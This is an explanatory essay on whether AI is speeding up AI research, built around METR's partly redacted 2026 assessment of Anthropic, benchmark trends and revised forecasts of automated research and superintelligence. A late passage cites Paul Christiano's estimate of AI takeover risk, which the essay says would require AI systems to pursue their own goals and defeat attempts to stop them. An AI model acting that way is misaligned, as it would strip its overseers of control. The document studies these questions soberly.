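FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98%, and according to the software company MindStudio, it reached 83% without writing out its reasoning. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the problems between those dates and reduced the set to 43 problems.

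ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI system can work out for itself how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day when run with additional software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model "a meaningful step change".

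Steady progress would also produce results like these, which look like acceleration. Going from 5% to 98% multiplies the odds of success by about 930, or just under ten doublings. If the odds doubled every six weeks, that would take about 14 months, roughly as long as it took on FrontierMath. Scores would rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top, because percentages stop at 100 while odds have no upper limit.

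How long a benchmark lasts also depends on its designers. METR says most benchmark developers write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, so they more or less design benchmarks to be short-lived. Model developers also train for the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Shrinking benchmark lifetimes could be evidence of acceleration only if each new benchmark started equally far beyond the best models of its day, which nobody has established.

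Tests can also hide acceleration when models already score near the maximum. Once a model scores 98%, a better model can gain at most two points. METR's old task suite had the same problem with time horizons above 16 hours.

### Whether released models have sped up again

The public record shows very fast progress and a faster rate since 2024, mainly in work that a computer can check. It doesn't clearly show a second acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes that one is under way, but accepts that the scores of released models can be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate otherwise. His evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. With those included, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according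 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Public data would be slow to show such a change even if every company were experiencing it. If the rate doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the best model would be less than four points above the old trend after three months, and Epoch AI's interval for a single recent model, GPT-5.2, is eight points wide. A rise from 15 to 20 points a year would take about nine months to produce the same gap. If progress accelerated further in the middle of 2026, the trend could therefore still look like a straight line at the end of the year.

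## Evidence from inside the AI companies

An AI company can notice a change in its own pace months before outsiders do, because it has test scores for unreleased models and records of how its researchers work. Anthropic let METR examine both between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its use of AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

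### What METR examined

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from going further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people.

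The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. The data included benchmark scores for internal models and historical data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data efficiency. Anthropic also provided headcounts, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration, collected data and commented on the analysis.

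METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. A bigger weakness is probably METR's dependence on Anthropic for the data and for much of the expertise needed to interpret it. METR couldn't easily tell what the company had left out. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR never reached a conclusion on that question.

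### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady progress again appears as a straight line. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year, with the interval running from about 18 to 34 months.

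Drawing partly on the redacted evidence, METR estimates overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to this view, though they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain. They had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Improvements get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from adding compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow unusually fast.

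AI as a whole was already advancing quickly in the earlier period, which begins in March 2024. Epoch AI found that public scores began to rise almost twice as fast that April. So if METR is right, Anthropic's acceleration is a second one, on top of the speed-up that came with reasoning models.

Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models.

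The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of how to analyse the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

| Speed-up compared with the earlier rate | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models |
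| 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI scores, with those models |
| 1.4 times | METR's analysis with models from all developers |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's results under other choices of analysis |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgement |

METR has two explanations for the 1.4. One is that Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to the underlying trend. There may also be a simpler reason. METR presumably had scores for unreleased models only from Anthropic, so if other companies had recently sped up too, the comparison would leave out their newest models.

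The estimate is sensitive to the baseline. If Anthropic's models were improving 25% faster before October 2025 than their scores suggest, the same recent growth would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.5, not 1.9. METR says it may have given too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If progress was unusually slow in that period, part of the apparent acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

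Even the lowest of these estimates is above 1, although 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no change. The evidence that Anthropic's pace rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular increase.

All the estimates also concern what METR calls "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, and that METR may be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work has been slower. Some of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so they may no longer measure all of a new model's gains. However, METR notes that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

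### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

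The best-supported part of this argument is METR's confident conclusion that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was still adding compute, but no faster than before, so the extra progress must have come from somewhere else. The source may have been AI, but Anthropic may also have hired more researchers, had a run of good ideas, or found a better training method, as developers did with reasoning models in 2024. METR's reasons for favoring AI over these explanations are mostly in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

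Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was doing little on its own. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon do so. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore counts as recursive self-improvement only under broad definitions of the term, which allow people to remain in charge.

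It also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the year, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without such growth. The AECI scores so far would also look much the same whether the pace rose once and stayed there or is still rising. If it rose only once, Anthropic would keep making as much progress each year as it used to make in about two, whereas if it is still rising, each new model would shorten the wait for the next.

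Which of these happens depends partly on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This assessment is useful because METR had data that economists who study these limits lack. But METR's understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its latest view. Readers can't assess the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the details.

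### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

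The redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusions, but they didn't determine those conclusions. METR says it was free to publish its highest-level judgements about risk. Anthropic chose which data to supply and its staff helped interpret them, which could have biased the result. However, METR's access to many kinds of internal records makes a large bias less likely. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

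Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding a figure for how fast algorithms are improving. Competitors would learn much less from that figure, and outsiders need it to estimate the returns to research.

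McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

METR has more freedom under a separate arrangement. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

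### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She converts the overall speed-up into a speed-up of research labour in three steps.

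The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. Suppose both used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means getting two years of growth in one, or 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

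In general, if algorithms used to improve at a rate g and training compute grew at a rate c (both as continuous growth rates), and overall progress becomes m times as fast, then:

required speed-up in algorithmic progress = m + (m − 1) × c/g

When m is 2, the result is always more than 2. In the example, c equals g, so the result is 3. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, it would be 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

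In the second step, Cotra allows for the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. She uses a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights for labour and experimental compute, in which output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

This step depends heavily on the weights. If labour's weight is a third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the requirement is the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times as much labour. In the harmonic-mean model from the earlier discussion of bottlenecks, no amount of extra labour could double research output with a fixed amount of compute. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, that model is probably too pessimistic. The alternative is that AI has also helped Anthropic get much more research out of its chips, for example by making experiments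 use less compute or by choosing better ones.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so they need increasing amounts of labour to stay at the new pace. If, leaving compute aside, keeping the old pace took 50% more labour each year and hiring supplied it, a year at double the pace would take 2.25 times as much labour, because it would bring two years of rising difficulty. Hiring would still provide only 1.5 times as much, so AI's multiplier on labour would have to grow by half over the year, from 4–9 to 6–13.5. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress the required multiplier may now be about 10, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

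She says it is better to picture a researcher who thinks, reads and does everything else ten times as fast than to picture ten people for every researcher, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it hired.

The result is much less certain than it looks, because the first two steps magnify any error in the starting figure. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of either 1.3-fold or 3-fold. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally to progress, a 1.3-fold acceleration would require algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast, and about 2.6 times as much labour. A 3-fold acceleration would require algorithmic progress five times as fast, and 25 times as much labour. The lower labour figure is not far above the gains that technical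 workers reported in METR's survey, while the higher one would mean that AI had already transformed the work.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees give figures close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

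Cotra finds the agreement between 10 and 12 surprisingly good, but her method could have produced anything from about 3 to 25, so matching one set of polls is a weak test. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae gives two reasons: people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't mean the whole company moves faster. An engineer might write code 12 times as fast but still have to wait for the same experiments, meetings and reviews.

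METR was just as sceptical of a survey that suggested the opposite. In February, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and the possible answers were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR now thinks this acceleration has begun.

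Records of work are less subjective than opinions. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, used Anthropic's figures on its code output in the second quarter of 2026 to argue that AI had plausibly more than doubled what the company's researchers could do. The argument depends on what limits them besides coding. If they used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, even instantaneous coding could at most double the number of projects they finish. The amount of code they write could also at most double, provided none was wasted. A larger increase in code would suggest that fast coding can partly make up for slow work elsewhere.

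It could also mean that much of the extra code is worth less. One commenter on Kwa's post says they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

### How much of the research AI does

The companies have begun to measure how much of the work AI does, instead of how much faster people work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might make the same mistakes in judging the work as in doing it.

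Claude could not double the pace of research just by taking over 26% of the work. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did that share instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the rest about 1.5 times as fast. Most of the gain must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

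The index could also rise without research getting any faster. A company might hand over routine jobs first because they are the easiest to check, and its researchers might still spend most of their time on the few decisions that matter. But if Claude takes over a task that has been delaying everyone, the benefit could be much larger than the task's share of the work.

OpenAI's measurements come from research tasks its own staff give their agents. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, agents were completing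 46% of short research tasks on their own.

In September, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as essentially flat, even though scores on public benchmarks had kept rising. The later data in his November follow-up showed only limited growth. This is good evidence against assuming that higher benchmark scores translate directly into automated research. It is also a reason to be careful with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on benchmarks.

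A flat success rate is weak evidence that the agents have stopped improving. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they will probably try harder ones as the agents get better, so the success rate could stay the same while the agents become much more useful. Sorting the tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two hour-long tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A fairer measure would give successive models the same set of real tasks.

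OpenAI's data and METR's conclusion are also compatible. Agents could fail at most long tasks and still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so the two companies may be progressing at different rates.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to compute or other inputs.

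In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

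In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

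In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) assessed whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether Opus 5.5 would now do so. METR had ten working days to test the model on five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for the model put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

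By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors, in the filing for its initial public offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy.

The policy's wording could support either position. METR compares Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace over about a year and a half, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic improved its models unusually quickly for part of that period, the acceleration relative to that faster rate would be less than 1.9. However, AI may already have been helping with research by mid-2025, and excluding those months could lower the baseline and make the acceleration larger. The policy also requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration, which is a weaker claim than METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of it.

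The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic could therefore argue for a long time that it had not quite crossed a threshold of exactly 2, even if its central estimate were correct. A rule that took effect once there was, say, a one-in-four chance that progress had doubled would be harder to postpone, and on METR's figures it would already apply.

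## Forecasts and how they have moved

METR's report moved some forecasts by years within a week. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, had expected AI to replace human AI researchers around 2030. He now expects it in 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Three weeks after the report, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind had a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The 13-year difference is partly real disagreement and partly due to Lifland forecasting the replacement of AI researchers while Erdil was forecasting full automation.

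### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Its systems could still be mediocre at law or medicine at that point. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.

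The large surveys use other definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, that asks about "high-level machine intelligence". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), covers panels of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two long-running questions about "general AI".

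| Survey | Date | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| FRI, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
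| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a Turing test and exams, and plays a classic video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system": this one must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |

All of these forecasts predate METR's report, and the AI Impacts survey also predates reasoning models. The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. An AI system could transform AI research without being able to assemble a model car, and FRI's definition excludes a system that beats professionals in every office job but one. FRI's experts gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Their median assumes that the panel will agree by then, and without that assumption it would be later than 2050.

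Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers who publish on AI when machines could do every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. When it asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers ought to be much closer. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. These researchers evidently don't have stable views about dates this far ahead.

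In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers specifically about the automation of AI research. Twenty named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence, though they disagreed about its timing and speed. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If so, outsiders will be forecasting from old information, as they were in 2026 until METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models.

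### The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts, but most of them thought 2027 or 2028 was the single most likely time.

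AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less before it could do the whole job. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported the change as a reprieve for humanity, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had an earlier median of late 2029 for an Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), dated 2 April.

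Until the summer, the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a developer would need to reach the horizon of an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) identified two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises.

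In August they therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one based on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They preferred the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For example, if engineers now work twice as fast and uplift minus 1 doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast in six months, five times as fast in a year and nine times as fast in 18 months. The new methods made the project's dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

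### The update after METR's report

That forecast changed in less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

They convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This fits METR's guess that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI (2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7). The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until five months later. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given it less than a 4% chance by November 2026, and the other versions forecast even slower progress.

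The team tried several ways of projecting when SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace in a straight line until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
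| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming the software loop sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company. The second method relies on staff polls that METR considered very weak evidence, and Davidson's model assumes the strong feedback that sceptics dispute.

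The earliest date also deserves the least trust. The model assigned a very low probability to a speed-up this large, so the runs that match it are extreme. In the median matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is possible, but OpenAI's staff still thought in October that they were better than AI at picking promising directions. When the team also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May, the model's dates became later.

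Lifland and colleagues considered the matter urgent, so they published quickly, without having worked out why their model was wrong. They acknowledge that the post may contain modelling errors but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make it impossible to tell whether their forecast had been right.

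### Christiano, Erdil and the software loop

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a less definite forecast. Speaking for himself rather than OpenAI in an interview on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant systems so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them.

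He also said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) presents in full his lectures from the same month, in which he described a high risk within three years, and roughly even odds if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could supply such numbers, so they are only his opinion. His takeover estimates are a poor guide to how fast he expects AI to improve, because a takeover would also require AI systems to pursue their own goals and defeat attempts to stop them.

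These forecasts drew so much attention partly because several came at once. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married. Kokotajlo and Lifland also commented on Cotra's post about METR's report before she published it, so their forecasts shouldn't count as independent readings of the evidence. Mother Jones adds that even most people worried about extreme risks think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

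Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software loop. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that in the next three years it will compress about ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects faster progress to remove weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough for such confidence. They nevertheless agreed that even a 20% chance would require governments to have a workable plan.

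Zvi falls between them. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after failing to update on what the companies had been saying for months. That criticism seems fair if someone's median moved by three years because of one heavily redacted document.

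### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The progress this requires can be measured in "old years", where one old year is the progress Anthropic made in a year before it sped up. Anthropic now moves at double that pace, so it makes two old years of progress each calendar year.

Nobody knows how many old years separate today's systems from superintelligence. The table shows how long four or ten old years of progress would take under different assumptions about the pace, with a starting pace of 2.

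| What happens to the pace | Time to make 4 old years of progress | Time to make 10 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 24 months | 60 months |
| It doubles every calendar year | 15 months | 26 months |
| It doubles every six months | 11 months | 18 months |
| It doubles with every two old years of progress | 13 months | 17 months |
| It doubles with every old year of progress | 8 months | 9 months |

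In the last two rows, progress itself raises the pace. If the pace doubles with every D old years of progress, progress in the model becomes infinite after D/(2 ln 2) calendar years, or about 0.72D. The distance to superintelligence hardly affects the date, because most of the progress comes in the last few months. Progress would become infinite within a year only if the pace doubled with less than 1.4 old years of progress.

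There is little evidence for any particular row. Suppose AI's speed-up did rise from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November, as in the AI Futures Project's slower case. That is half a doubling in six months, during which Anthropic made about one old year of progress. These two points fit both a pace that doubles every calendar year and one that doubles with every two old years of progress. Neither pace brings four old years of progress within 12 months, and they differ by nine months in how long ten would take. The points also fit a single rise that has already ended.

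AI's multiplier on research labour has to keep compounding. It must grow even to hold the pace at 2, as Cotra argues. If the multiplier froze at today's level, the pace would gradually fall back towards the old one.

Doubling the pace of progress again would take much more research labour. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour and experimental compute have equal weights, that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and that compute keeps growing as before. On those assumptions, raising the overall pace from two to four times its old rate would require algorithmic progress to go from three to seven times its old rate. Research labour would have to rise from 9 to 49 times what it would be without AI, more than a fivefold increase, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If labour's weight were only a third, the increase would be nearly 13-fold.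 Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity gain had doubled in a few months. A year of such doublings might be enough for the fivefold increase, but probably not for the 13-fold one.

If AI progress continues at twice the old pace, superintelligence arrives within a year only if it is no more than two years away at the old pace. Two years at the old pace is still a great deal of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, so two years at that rate would add about 30 points, compared with 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The AI Futures Project's straight-line projection reaches SAR by the end of 2027 without any further acceleration. If that is right, a constant pace would delay superintelligence but not the automation of AI research, and the pace would probably not stay constant once AI had taken over the research.

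### The forecasting record

Experts have often underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who follow AI research closely have also underestimated acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to thezvi.

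Kokotajlo's earlier record is one reason people take him seriously. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026 that Astral Codex Ten considers largely correct. But he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that had not appeared by 2025. The favourable assessment comes from a collaborator, and one good forecast can be partly luck.

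Progress was at first slower than AI 2027 predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, although these were the easiest to check. The project's own grading of its 2025 predictions was less favourable, with quantitative measures advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. Uplift, the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, had the worst result, at 17% of the prediction.

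By November 2026, the project thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be right if AI gave little help in 2025 and much more in 2026. But the uplift estimate and METR's estimate for Anthropic measure different things, which may explain some of the apparent reversal.

Naam argues that AI is still well behind popular projections, which imply that by 2027 AI systems should complete tasks that would take people years. He finds that the gap between these projections and AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks is widening each month. He uses little, if any, data from Anthropic, which has released less detail. His evidence is good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on time horizons alone. It is weaker against the November update, because most of its methods start from the speed of research instead.

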